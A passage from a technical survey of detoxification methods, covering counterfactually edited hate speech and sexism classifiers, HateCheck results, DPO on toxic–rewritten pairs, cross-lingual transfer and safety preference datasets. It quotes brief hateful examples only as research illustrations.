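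The experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, not DPO, but the point about contrast carries over. What a pair teaches depends on the other pairs in the dataset, so it can't be established by inspecting pairs one at a time. Pairs that differ only in swearing, with the winner chosen at random, shift weight from swearing to insults. Pairs that remove the rude word but keep the insult, as in APPDIA's example of replacing "idiot" with "not competent", can shift it the other way. Mixed into a corpus where rude words and contempt otherwise disappear together, such pairs would teach a model to penalize the rude word but not the contempt.

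## Classifiers trained on minimal edits of hateful text

A rewriter who has to keep a text's meaning also keeps any harm in its message. For some classifier training datasets, editors instead change the meaning, altering only the words needed to flip the text's label from hateful to not hateful or back. The classifier then trains on both versions as separate labelled examples. Researchers call such training sets counterfactually augmented data.

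### Why the edits should teach the concept

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced the method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, using movie reviews. They paid crowd workers $0.65 per review to reverse the sentiment, from negative to positive or positive to negative, without making unnecessary changes. In one review of a sports movie, a worker changed the "worst ever" scenes to the "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

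This should work because the edited pairs even out how often incidental words appear under each label. In ordinary reviews, "horror" turns up more often in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so a classifier learns to treat genre as evidence of opinion. An editor can make a negative review positive without deleting "horror", so each negative review with the word gains a positive version that also has it. Across the pairs, the word then no longer predicts the label, and only what the editors changed does.

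A linear classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 1,707 original reviews got 80% of original test reviews right but only 51% of edited ones, about the level of guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87% to 82%. The fairest test compared BERT trained on about 3,400 original reviews with BERT trained on the same number of reviews, half of them edits. Training with edits made BERT slightly worse on reviews like those in training (88.5% against 90.2%) but better on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%).

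BERT could also distinguish edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the edits left detectable traces. These did little harm here because workers had edited positive reviews to be negative and negative reviews to be positive, which made an edited review as likely to be positive as negative.

### The hate speech and sexism sets

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) presents the main collection for hate speech. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators wrote texts meant to fool a classifier, and the researchers retrained it after each round. From the second round on, half of the new entries were minimal edits, about 15,000 of the dataset's 41,255 entries. Some edits made hateful text non-hateful, and others did the reverse. Annotators replaced the target ("black people" became "the local council"), reversed the sentiment, negated the attack ("Muslims are not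 a threat to the UK"), or put the hateful statement in quotation marks and commented on it. A second annotator checked every edit.

In *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues did the same for sexism, but only from sexist to non-sexist. Crowd workers earned 20 cents for each message they successfully rewrote. For example, a worker could fix the claim that women are usually "not as smart as men" by deleting "not" or replacing "smart" with "tall". Five raters checked each result, and the researchers threw out the 2.3% that were still sexist.

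Samory and colleagues based their definition of sexism on psychological questionnaires and separated sexist content from sexist phrasing, much as one might separate a harmful message from rude words. Most of the sexist tweets they collected were civil in tone. The Perspective API did worse on the tweets than a rule that flagged every message containing a gendered word. Samory and colleagues attribute this to Perspective detecting aggressive phrasing but missing sexist opinions in neutral language.

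Their edits had a mixed effect on a linear classifier. Without them, one of its strongest signs that a message was not sexist was "kat", the name of a television host whom viewers had attacked rudely but not in a sexist way. With the edits in the training data, "kat" was no longer among the strongest signs. But the weight of "man" as a sign of sexism rose from 2.05 to 2.80, and "women", which had not been among the five strongest signs of sexism, joined them with a weight of 3.19. The classifier had come to depend more on words for gender, which most harmless remarks about women also contain.

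### HateCheck

Whether such dependence matters depends on how a classifier treats harmless texts about the same groups. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built a test for this, with 3,728 short cases sorted into 29 types. Eighteen types are hateful. The other eleven are harmless texts that differ minimally from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" against "I hate immigrants". The researchers chose the types partly from interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. They then tested two BERT classifiers, each trained on an existing hate speech dataset, and Perspective. The table shows how many harmless cases each one got right:

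| Harmless cases | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 21% | 59% | 84% |
| Praise of a group | 22% | 53% | 54% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 13% | 12% | 4% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 27% | 33% | 16% |

These classifiers rarely misclassified text because of swearing. They made mistakes mainly when a sentence named a group, especially when hostile words appeared next to the name and the rest of the sentence rejected them.

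Vidgen and colleagues evaluated their own classifiers on HateCheck, and accuracy rose from 60% for the first to 95% for the last. The second classifier, which they trained before any edits existed, recognized only 67% of the harmless cases, while the last recognized 93%. The edits may not explain all of this improvement, because the later rounds also added thousands of new unedited texts. In the second round, annotators had worked from a list of known weaknesses that overlaps with HateCheck's types, so Vidgen and colleagues warn that the test may not be fully independent of their data.

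### The same amount of data, with and without edits

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, removed most of these complications. They trained one classifier on original texts only and another on a set of the same size in which edits replaced some of the originals. For hate speech, they used Vidgen and colleagues' data, about half originals and half edits. For sexism, they used Samory and colleagues' data, with 50% sexist originals, 25% non-sexist originals and 25% non-sexist edits, because no edits from non-sexist to sexist existed. The classifiers, BERT and a logistic regression based only on which words a text contains, are small and old by current standards. But the design isolates the effect of pairing better than most later work, which also changes the amount or source of the data.

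Both test sets consist of difficult cases. One takes posts from other datasets and keeps only those that name a group (for hate speech) or contain a gendered word (for sexism). The other is HateCheck, of which the sexism classifiers saw only the cases about women. Macro F1, the overall score, averages the results for the harmful and the harmless class, with 1 as a perfect score. In each cell, the first number is for training on originals only and the second for training with edits:

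| Test set | Classifier | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, other datasets | BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hate speech, other datasets | Logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.93 → 0.53 |
| Sexism, other datasets | BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Sexism, other datasets | Logistic regression | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.56 |
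| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.28 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.32 |

Training with edits raised the overall score and lowered the share of missed texts in every row. It also raised the false positive rate in seven of the eight rows. For BERT on sexism, that rate rose from 0.16 to 0.37.

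A classifier can catch more harmful texts just by flagging more texts, so a fairer measure subtracts the false positive rate from the share of harmful texts caught. The difference is zero for a classifier that flags texts at random. On posts from other datasets, training on the edits raised BERT's difference from 0.20 to 0.33 for hate speech and from 0.20 to 0.30 for sexism, so BERT got better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. On HateCheck's cases about women, the difference went from 0.11 to 0.10 even though the F1 score rose, so BERT had only become more likely to flag texts, harmful or not.

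Whether catching more hateful posts justifies the extra false alarms depends on how common hate is. On the hate speech test, which has 625 hateful and 865 harmless posts, BERT with edits catches about 125 more hateful posts but raises about 60 more false alarms. If one in twenty posts naming a group were hateful, the same rates would mean 100 more hateful posts caught and 665 more harmless ones flagged in every 10,000 such posts. Sen and colleagues point out that the harmless posts flagged may include people's reports of hate they have suffered.

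The exception in the table is BERT on HateCheck's hate speech cases, where the false positive rate fell from 0.24 to 0.08. Sen and colleagues looked at the harmless cases that only the classifier trained on edits got right and found praise of minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". About 55% of the hate speech edits change a word that expresses a feeling, and the same kind of change separates such praise from hate. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the result less general. HateCheck's harmless cases are also minimal edits of hateful ones, so training on similar edits helps on this test. On ordinary posts, the false positive rate went up.

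### Changing the target or changing the attitude

One explanation for the false alarms is which words the editors changed. Sen, Samory and colleagues had sorted the edits with word lists in an earlier paper, *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021). One type of edit changes the words most closely tied to the concept, which they took to be group names for hate speech and gendered words for sexism. For example, an editor made "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". The other type uses devices that work for many subjects, such as negation or hedging. Editors changed gendered words in 79% of the sexism edits but group names in only 23% of the hate speech edits. This may be one reason false alarms rose so much more for sexism.

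Suppose a dataset has 100 hateful posts that all contain the word "immigrants", and editors write a harmless version of each. If they always replace that word, it occurs in 100 hateful texts and no harmless ones, so it perfectly predicts hate in this dataset. If they always keep the word and negate the attack or change the attitude, it occurs in 100 texts of each kind and doesn't help predict hate. If they use each approach for half the posts, it occurs in 100 hateful and 50 harmless texts.

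Replacing the name can also make contempt look irrelevant to the label. One editor changed the target of a sneer, "the antithesis of hard work", from immigrants to "my brother". The new text is correctly labelled not hateful, since hate speech by definition targets a group, but both texts contain the same contempt. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove a version of this for a simple linear model, in which a relevant feature that editors never change becomes indistinguishable from a spurious one. Under the proof's assumptions, the model does worse than one trained without any edits if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

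They found the same weakness in a real task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on edits that only insert words scored 55% on edits involving negation, while a model trained without edits scored 69%. When they held the amount of data constant and mixed in more types of edit, accuracy on a different dataset rose.

A hate speech classifier needs both types of edit because hate speech combines hostility with a target group. The classifier can learn from edits that replace the target that hostility alone is not hate speech, and from edits that change the attitude that naming a group is not enough either. In the 2022 study, Sen and colleagues trained BERT on each type separately and on equal parts of both, with edits making up 20% of the training data. On HateCheck, the classifiers trained only on changed names or gender words had the highest false positive rates,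 for both hate speech and sexism. For hate speech, the mixture lowered that rate without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on posts from other datasets, so the case for mixing rests mainly on the HateCheck results and the reasoning above.

An edit can also change the group named in a post and keep the label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, replaced one group's name with another's and penalized a BERT classifier for scoring the two versions differently. They did this only where the new sentence was at least as likely as the old one under the language model GPT-2, because some hateful stereotypes make sense for one group only. F1 rose from 78.5 to 82.0 on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and stayed at 73.3 on posts from the social network Gab. False positive rates on harmless newspaper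 sentences also varied less across groups, with their standard deviation falling from 11.5 to 2.0 for the Stormfront classifier and from 6.6 to 2.4 for the Gab one. Hiding all group names from the classifier instead of swapping them lowered F1 on both datasets, so the names carry information that helps classification. These swaps resemble ties in preference training, since both add pairs in which a feature changes but the correct judgment stays the same.

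### Edits by people and by machines

Editing by hand is slow, so Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) tested in *People Make Better Edits* whether language models could do it instead. They generated edits with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, a system based on GPT-2, and trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on each set. The classifier trained on human edits did best on hate speech from other datasets, while a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits were the most useful of the machine-written ones.

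The main problem was that the systems often failed to flip the label. Two of the researchers read 100 edits from each system for each task and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not changed the category. For ChatGPT alone the shares were 14% and 42%, which implies averages of about 79% and 84% for the other two systems. Flan-T5, for instance, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a stereotype. The researchers had deliberately trained on unchecked edits, so these failed edits entered the training data with the wrong label. Some of ChatGPT's refusals to make a harmless text hateful also got past the filter, and its apologies became training examples of hate speech.

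ChatGPT also made larger edits than people did, changing 14.5 words or word parts per hate speech edit compared with their 6.7. Larger edits add more accidental differences to each pair, which defeats part of the purpose of a minimal edit. These systems date from 2023, and newer models would probably flip labels more reliably, but developers would still need to check both the label and the size of the change.

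The problem with group names would remain even with better editors. Sen and colleagues found that the classifier learned hateful edits more easily when the editor had added a group's name, and they warn that this could strengthen the link between such names and hate.

### What carries over to preference training

The reasoning about what changes within a pair applies at least as well to DPO as to classifiers. A classifier has to learn from the whole dataset that "immigrants" occurs equally often under both labels, whereas in DPO a name that both texts share largely cancels within the pair. If the rewrite replaces "immigrants" with "my brother", as in the sneer about immigrants, DPO directly raises the probability of "my brother" relative to "immigrants" in that sentence. A text generator trained on many such pairs might learn to avoid mentioning immigrants at all, though none of these studies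 trained one.

The classifiers' error rates don't carry over to language models trained with DPO. A classifier judges each text separately and needs a threshold between harmful and harmless, which is why it can become too quick to flag. The DPO loss only compares two texts and has no such threshold. The nearest equivalent of a false alarm in a chatbot is over-refusal, and we can't estimate the size of that effect from a rise from 0.36 to 0.43 in BERT. ParaDetox's rewrites are supposed to keep the message, so these results are evidence about how pairing works, not about what ParaDetox in particular would teach.

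Editing in both directions should also be a useful precaution when building preference pairs. In the parallel corpora, as in the sexism set, the edited text is always the harmless one, so any trace of the editor's style marks the preferred answer. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators also edited harmless texts to make them hateful. In preference pairs built that way, the edited text would sometimes be the rejected one, so the editor's style would be a much weaker cue to which answer is preferred.

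## Training text generators on toxic–rewritten pairs

A classifier can learn from a toxic text and its rewrite separately, but preference training needs a prompt that both texts respond to, and most parallel corpora don't include prompts. How the two responses differ besides toxicity depends on how the developer obtains the prompt and who writes the responses.

### Finding a prompt for each pair

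The simplest way to use ParaDetox for preference training is to give every pair the same general instruction as its prompt, which teaches a model to favour the politer sentence whatever the conversation. APPDIA includes the comment being answered, so a model can learn to prefer a polite reply to a specific comment. A developer can also use the toxic sentence as the prompt. The rejected response is then a copy of the prompt, and the model learns to rewrite rude text, which is a different skill from staying polite in conversation.

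In human-written pairs, neither text comes from the model being trained. If the model would almost never have produced the toxic sentence, making that sentence less likely may change little about what it does write. *Click* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by sampling 20 continuations of each prompt from the model and building up to five contrasting pairs from them. Both texts in a pair then fit the prompt and come from the same model, but they may be about different things. Having a model rewrite its own toxic output comes closer to keeping both the source and the content constant.

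### Pairs that a model makes by correcting itself

Zhang and colleagues had four chat models correct themselves in this way, using prompts from ToxiGen. Each prompt contains a few statements about a minority group for the model to continue. To save computation, the researchers first had each model list the toxic expressions in its own continuations of 8,000 prompts, and kept the 50 most frequent as signal words. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top five were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible".

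The models then continued 20,000 prompts. Whenever a model produced a signal word, it judged whether its text so far was toxic. If so, it rewrote the text and continued from the rewrite, and the two versions became a preference pair. Selection starts from words, as it did in the Ukrainian corpus, so a contemptuous continuation without a signal word never became a pair. But these lists are broader than lists of swear words. Qwen2.5-7B's list includes "not", which can get in through phrases such as "are not capable of being civilized".

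The rewriting prompt asks the model to preserve the core meaning, but its examples change it. One turns the complaint that students are lazy and don't want to work into the remark that they "may benefit from additional motivation and support". This drops most of the accusation along with the rude word, so such pairs do contain information about the harmful message. Having one model write both halves of each pair removes many accidental differences in style, but the prompt adds a deliberate one by calling for a focus on "growth and potential rather than criticism". A model trained on the pairs could simply learn to sound encouraging.

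Zhang and colleagues trained each model with DPO on its own pairs and, in separate runs, on ParaDetox and on the pairs that ChatGPT wrote for DetoxLLM. Each trained model then continued 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts. The table shows the share of continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5:

| Model | Before training | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | Self-made pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
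| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

All three kinds of pair helped every model, and the self-made pairs helped most. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not fall after training on them. But the worst outputs hardly improved. The most toxic continuation from each model still scored above 90% for toxicity.

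We would expect Perspective scores in the ParaDetox column to fall whether models learned only to avoid certain words or learned something more. Although ParaDetox consists largely of rude comments and ToxiGen's prompts contain almost no swearing, a model can continue a politely worded stereotype with words like "stupid", which ParaDetox pairs train against.

The advantage of the self-made pairs is also hard to interpret. Their prompts came from ToxiGen, like the test prompts, so the pairs may only be closer to the test rather than better. For three of the four models, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also ten times as high for the self-made pairs as for ParaDetox. For the fourth, Llama-3-8B, ParaDetox had the higher rate and more pairs (15,000 against 9,230), but the self-made pairs still did better by 8.6 percentage points. The learning rate therefore can't explain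 the whole advantage, though it may explain part of the much larger gap for Qwen.

Two smaller experiments with Llama-3.2-3B help to separate the effect of the pairs' quality from that of similarity between the training and test prompts. One used 4,000 ParaDetox sentences as test prompts. Before training, the model's continuations were toxic 9.16% of the time. Training on the self-made ToxiGen pairs lowered this by a fifth, to 7.30%, whereas the same pairs had cut toxicity on ToxiGen by three quarters. Pairs that the model made from 6,000 other ParaDetox sentences lowered it to 6.38%, although they came from far fewer prompts, so similarity to the test prompts evidently matters a great deal.

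In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the self-correcting model and CMD the same 6,000 ToxiGen prompts. CMD is an earlier automatic method that uses Perspective to find toxic passages and a separate language model to rewrite them. Training on CMD's pairs reduced the share of toxic outputs on a common test set from 26.8% to 14.4%, while training on the self-correcting model's pairs reduced it to 11.4%. The self-correcting model's pairs therefore seem somewhat better, but by much less than the comparison with ParaDetox suggests.

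All these figures come from Perspective, so some of the continuations it scored as non-toxic may be polite stereotypes. One test avoided this problem by having the 3B model classify 10,000 tweets that people had labelled for implicit hate. After training on self-made pairs, its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%. But its AUC, which measures how well it separates hateful from harmless tweets regardless of how common each kind is, rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Most of the gain in accuracy probably came from a change in how readily the model called a tweet hateful.

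### Pairs from clean and toxic conversations

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, obtained both responses without rewriting. They simulated Reddit discussions of politics in which language models replied to one another. They ran each discussion twice from the same post, instructing the first commenter to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The later commenters had the same neutral instructions in both runs, but they tended to be more hostile when the first commenter was hostile.

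For each later turn, the researchers used the reply from the constructive discussion as the chosen response and the reply from the hostile one as the rejected response. They kept a pair only if the rejected reply scored more than 0.1 higher than the chosen one on Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. This left about 4,000 pairs.

Both replies get the hostile discussion as their prompt, even though the chosen reply came from the constructive one. Wang and colleagues explain that if each reply kept its own discussion as the prompt, the model would learn only to keep writing as it already does in each situation. DPO's derivation also requires a shared prompt. But the chosen reply may answer comments that the hostile discussion doesn't contain, so a model could learn both to stay civil and to ignore what others have said.

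DPO on these pairs halved the average toxicity of the last reply in hostile discussions, from 0.121 to 0.060, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had much less effect on the worst replies, lowering the 95th percentile of toxicity for later replies from 0.90 to 0.78. Rewriting toxic messages before they entered the discussion, without any training, lowered the average to 0.031 and the 95th percentile to 0.17. Detoxify both selected the pairs and scored the results, so harm that it misses could have gone undetected in both steps.

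### English pairs and other languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested whether preference training on English text changes what a model writes in other languages, such as Korean. It should hardly do so if it only makes particular English words less likely. They trained six multilingual models with DPO on Lee and colleagues' 24,576 English pairs of Wikipedia continuations.

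Each model then continued about 1,000 prompts designed to elicit toxic text in each of 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian. Professional translators had adapted some of the prompts from English, and others were specific to a culture. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective, averaged over the languages:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on English pairs |
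|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues updated all the weights of the two smallest models but trained less than 2% as many parameters for the others. Fluency declined somewhat in every model.

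These results are strong evidence against the narrowest word-level account. The training never compared two Spanish words, so a change that affected only "moron" and other English insults could not have made Spanish text less toxic. DPO must have changed something inside the model that the languages share. In mGPT, Li and colleagues identified 36 internal units, out of 196,608, that promote toxic words and respond to toxic prompts in many languages. These units were less active across languages after DPO. Turning them down directly in the model before DPO reduced average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032.

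The shared feature could still reflect vocabulary. One of the units promotes words for sex and pornography in several languages. A multilingual model can represent "obscene word" as a single concept, just as it can represent contempt, so avoidance of rude words could transfer between languages as easily as avoidance of harm. The experiment rules out the explanation that the model only learned to avoid a list of English words, but not that it learned to avoid words it recognizes as rude across languages.

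Transfer also depended on how closely a model's representation of a language matched its representation of English. To measure this, Li and colleagues checked how often they could use mGPT's internal representation of a sentence to pick out its English translation from a set of 200. The correlation between this accuracy and the reduction in toxicity was 0.73. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian and other languages close to English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

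The published examples suggest that the model may also have learned to write like a reference work or a newspaper, since the chosen texts in the training data were ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences. One prompt is a threat to kill gay people. Before training, mGPT continued the threat in Chinese by adding the victims' families. After training, the speaker says he will judge them, which is still menacing but contains no rude word. The Spanish version turns into a news report in which a president confirms the deaths of some young people, and the English one ends "according to the release". Three examples from the smallest model are only weak evidence of this, but such a change in style would also lower Perspective scores in every language.

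Other kinds of safety training seem to transfer less well. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious instructions had limited effect in other languages, and one in which rewriting systems transferred poorly. The second result makes sense because a rewriting system has to find a suitable replacement in the new language, while a generator only has to avoid the toxic continuation. According to the survey by Dan and colleagues, later work confirms that detoxification can carry over between languages, but the effect varies with how much training text a language has, and detoxification can worsen writing outside English.

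### What the toxic half adds

A developer could also train on the rewrites alone. This makes every word of a rewrite more likely, including the words it shares with the original, without directly comparing "person" with "moron".

Abdollah Pour, Farinneya and colleagues (2023), in *COUNT*, studied this problem in rewriting systems. BART was pretrained to reconstruct its input, so it tends to copy a toxic sentence unchanged, and ordinary training on rewrites doesn't penalize the copy. An older remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty of $-\log(1 - p(y_l \mid y_l))$, where $p(y_l \mid y_l)$ is the probability that the model outputs the toxic sentence $y_l$ when given that sentence as input. But this also penalizes harmless words that the rewrite should keep.

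The COUNT loss instead compares the copy with the human rewrite $y_w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COUNT}} = -\log \frac{p(y_w \mid y_l)}{p(y_w \mid y_l) + p(y_l \mid y_l)} = -\log \sigma\big(\log p(y_w \mid y_l) - \log p(y_l \mid y_l)\big)$$

The second form is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model. Suppose the model gives the shared words a combined probability of 0.5 in both texts, the toxic word 0.8 and its replacement 0.2. The copy then has a probability of 0.4 and the rewrite 0.1. If training halved the combined probability of the shared words, the unlikelihood penalty would fall from 0.51 to 0.22, even though the toxic word would still be four times as likely as its replacement. The COUNT loss would stay at 1.61, because the probabilities of both texts would have halved.

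In practice, Abdollah Pour and colleagues add the COUNT loss to the ordinary loss on rewrites. They trained BART in three ways, using the same automatic scores as Logacheva and colleagues:

| Corpus | Training | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | Rewrites alone | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| ParaDetox | With unlikelihood | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
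| ParaDetox | With COUNT | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| APPDIA | Rewrites alone | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| APPDIA | With unlikelihood | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| APPDIA | With COUNT | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

On ParaDetox, the gain in non-toxicity is about 13 of the 671 test sentences. It is much larger on APPDIA, a smaller corpus whose toxic comments need more extensive rewriting. The APPDIA score for unlikelihood training looks wrong, because its three components multiply to 0.67, while in every other row the product is within about 0.01 of J. If 0.67 is closer to the correct score, comparing the two texts directly had almost no advantage over penalizing the copy on APPDIA. Another model, T5, scored 0.70 on APPDIA without either penalty, so the choice of starting model can matter as much as using the toxic half of each pair.

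The paper's sample outputs show how the comparison changes the rewrites. In one toxic sentence, the writer insults somebody and hopes they get shot. BART trained on rewrites alone removed the insult and wrote "Hope the person who did this to you gets shot". With COUNT, the ending became "gets caught", which also removes the wish for violence. In another case, training on rewrites alone shortened an obscene insult to "What a loser", and COUNT produced "What a person". Here the model seems to have made the familiar swap of "person" for an insult where it makes little sense, and the result still sounds contemptuous. Elsewhere, COUNT replaced a crude reference to a woman's body with "they". Abdollah Pour and colleagues point out that automatic scores, and perhaps some human raters, would miss such failures.

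Zhang and colleagues also adapted COUNT to a text generator, Llama-3.2-3B, and trained the model on human-written pairs from ParaDetox. On ParaDetox prompts, 6.63% of its continuations were toxic, compared with 6.38% after DPO on the pairs the model had made from ParaDetox sentences. With 4,000 prompts, the difference is about ten continuations.

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried training with and without the toxic half of each pair. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a short prefix, equivalent to 50 tokens, that goes before every prompt. The chosen responses came from a version of the model that Li and colleagues had detoxified, and the rejected ones came from the original.

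Training the prefix only to imitate the safer model's responses kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to its original level. The model favoured the safer response in about half of the pairs, no better than chance. DPO alone reduced toxicity but badly damaged fluency. Imitation followed by DPO achieved low toxicity and reasonable fluency. With this combination, the share of difficult prompts that drew at least one toxic response from Llama 2 fell from 99.2% to 12.5%, compared with 46.7% for the safer model it had been trained to imitate.

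This suggests that comparison with toxic text adds something that imitation doesn't, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. For imitation, Arif and colleagues used the safer model's single most likely response to each prompt. For DPO, they sampled 25 responses and chose the least toxic one, so the DPO stage had cleaner examples to learn from as well as toxic ones to avoid. Imitating only the least toxic responses would show how much of the improvement came from selecting them. The pairs were also separate responses rather than rewrites. In addition, a 50-token prefix may learn less from imitation than a whole model would.

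The same choice arises in pretraining, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers often filter out harmful documents at this stage, but Dan and colleagues warn that this can also remove dialects and the speech of minority groups. Rewriting the documents would keep their subjects in the training data, though a rewriter that standardizes the language could still erase the dialect. This approach amounts to training on rewrites alone, since the model gets no signal that the originals were worse. The fine-tuning results suggest the effect would be weak, but they come from models that had already learned to write abuse. A model trained only on rewrites from the start might never learn to write abuse well. However, a faithful rewrite keeps the harmful claim and presents it in respectable language, so a model pretrained on many such documents could learn to repeat the claim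 politely.

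## Pairs of harmful and harmless answers in alignment training

The rewriters of the parallel corpora have to preserve the meaning of a harmful text, but developers who train a chatbot to behave safely, as part of alignment training, don't. If a user asks how to bribe an official, the preferred answer should differ in content from the harmful one. A pair of such answers can therefore teach a model about content as well as wording.

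However, the two answers usually differ in many ways besides harmfulness. Developers normally sample them separately, so one may be longer, friendlier or better written than the other, or may be a refusal. A model trained on the pair can use any of these differences as a cue for which answer is preferred.

### Comparisons by crowd workers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known dataset of this kind, built at Anthropic. Crowd workers chatted with language models and saw two answers at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. If one answer offered a plan and the other was "I can't answer that", the worker would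 pick the plan, and training would treat the refusal as the preferred answer.

The first round produced 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmlessness. The researchers did not define harm and relied on the workers' intuitions. In a sample checked later, the workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers also left out comparisons in which a worker had expressed only the weakest preference. Some of these were probably close to ties, so they could have been useful with the winner chosen at random.

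The conversation continued from the answer the worker had picked, so attempts to provoke the model led to worse and worse answers. Bai and colleagues concluded that the data taught models what not to do but little about how to reply well to a harmful request, such as by explaining the problem and trying to talk the user out of it. A bare refusal was probably enough to score very well. Some of their early chatbots recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

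### Separate labels for safety and severity

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) recorded more about each answer. It contains 265,000 question–answer pairs, with answers from three small models based on Meta's Llama. Human annotators, assisted by GPT-4, labelled each pair as safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. People can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm needs the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups. Annotators then judged which of two answers to the same question was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmless.

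In one example, a user whose company faces a lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer suggests hiding the payment by using an intermediary, and the annotators labelled it unsafe, with moderate severity. The other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The annotators preferred the second answer on both counts.

In another example, both answers explain how to break into a government database, and both are labelled unsafe and severe. The annotators found one more helpful and the other less harmful. A single preference label would not show that the less harmful answer is still dangerous. With the safety labels, a developer can leave such pairs out, as Moya and colleagues did before they added their blue diamonds to this dataset.

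The sampling method makes the two answers even less alike. Ji and colleagues generated one answer and ten more candidates, found the three candidates least similar to the first answer, and drew the second answer from these after removing garbled text. The resulting pairs are close to the opposite of minimal edits. They give annotators a clear choice but also differ in ways unrelated to safety.

The harm in this dataset seldom comes from rude words. In a test by Ji and colleagues, the Perspective API flagged only 11% of the unsafe question–answer pairs, while Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 87%. Llama Guard 2 also raised more false alarms (11% against 5%), but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. A chatbot that learned only to avoid swearing from this data would still give most of the unsafe answers. Wording does sometimes matter, since the annotation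 guidelines count a list of swear words as unsafe even when the user has asked for one.

Keeping the two preferences separate also seems to help in training. When the model based on Llama 3 8B was trained on a single overall preference, its answers beat the original model's on harmlessness 86.8% of the time, and training on separate preferences raised this to 92.5%. The win rate on helpfulness also rose, from 82.5% to 87.8%. However, the two versions used different training algorithms, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

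### Answers that a model revises itself

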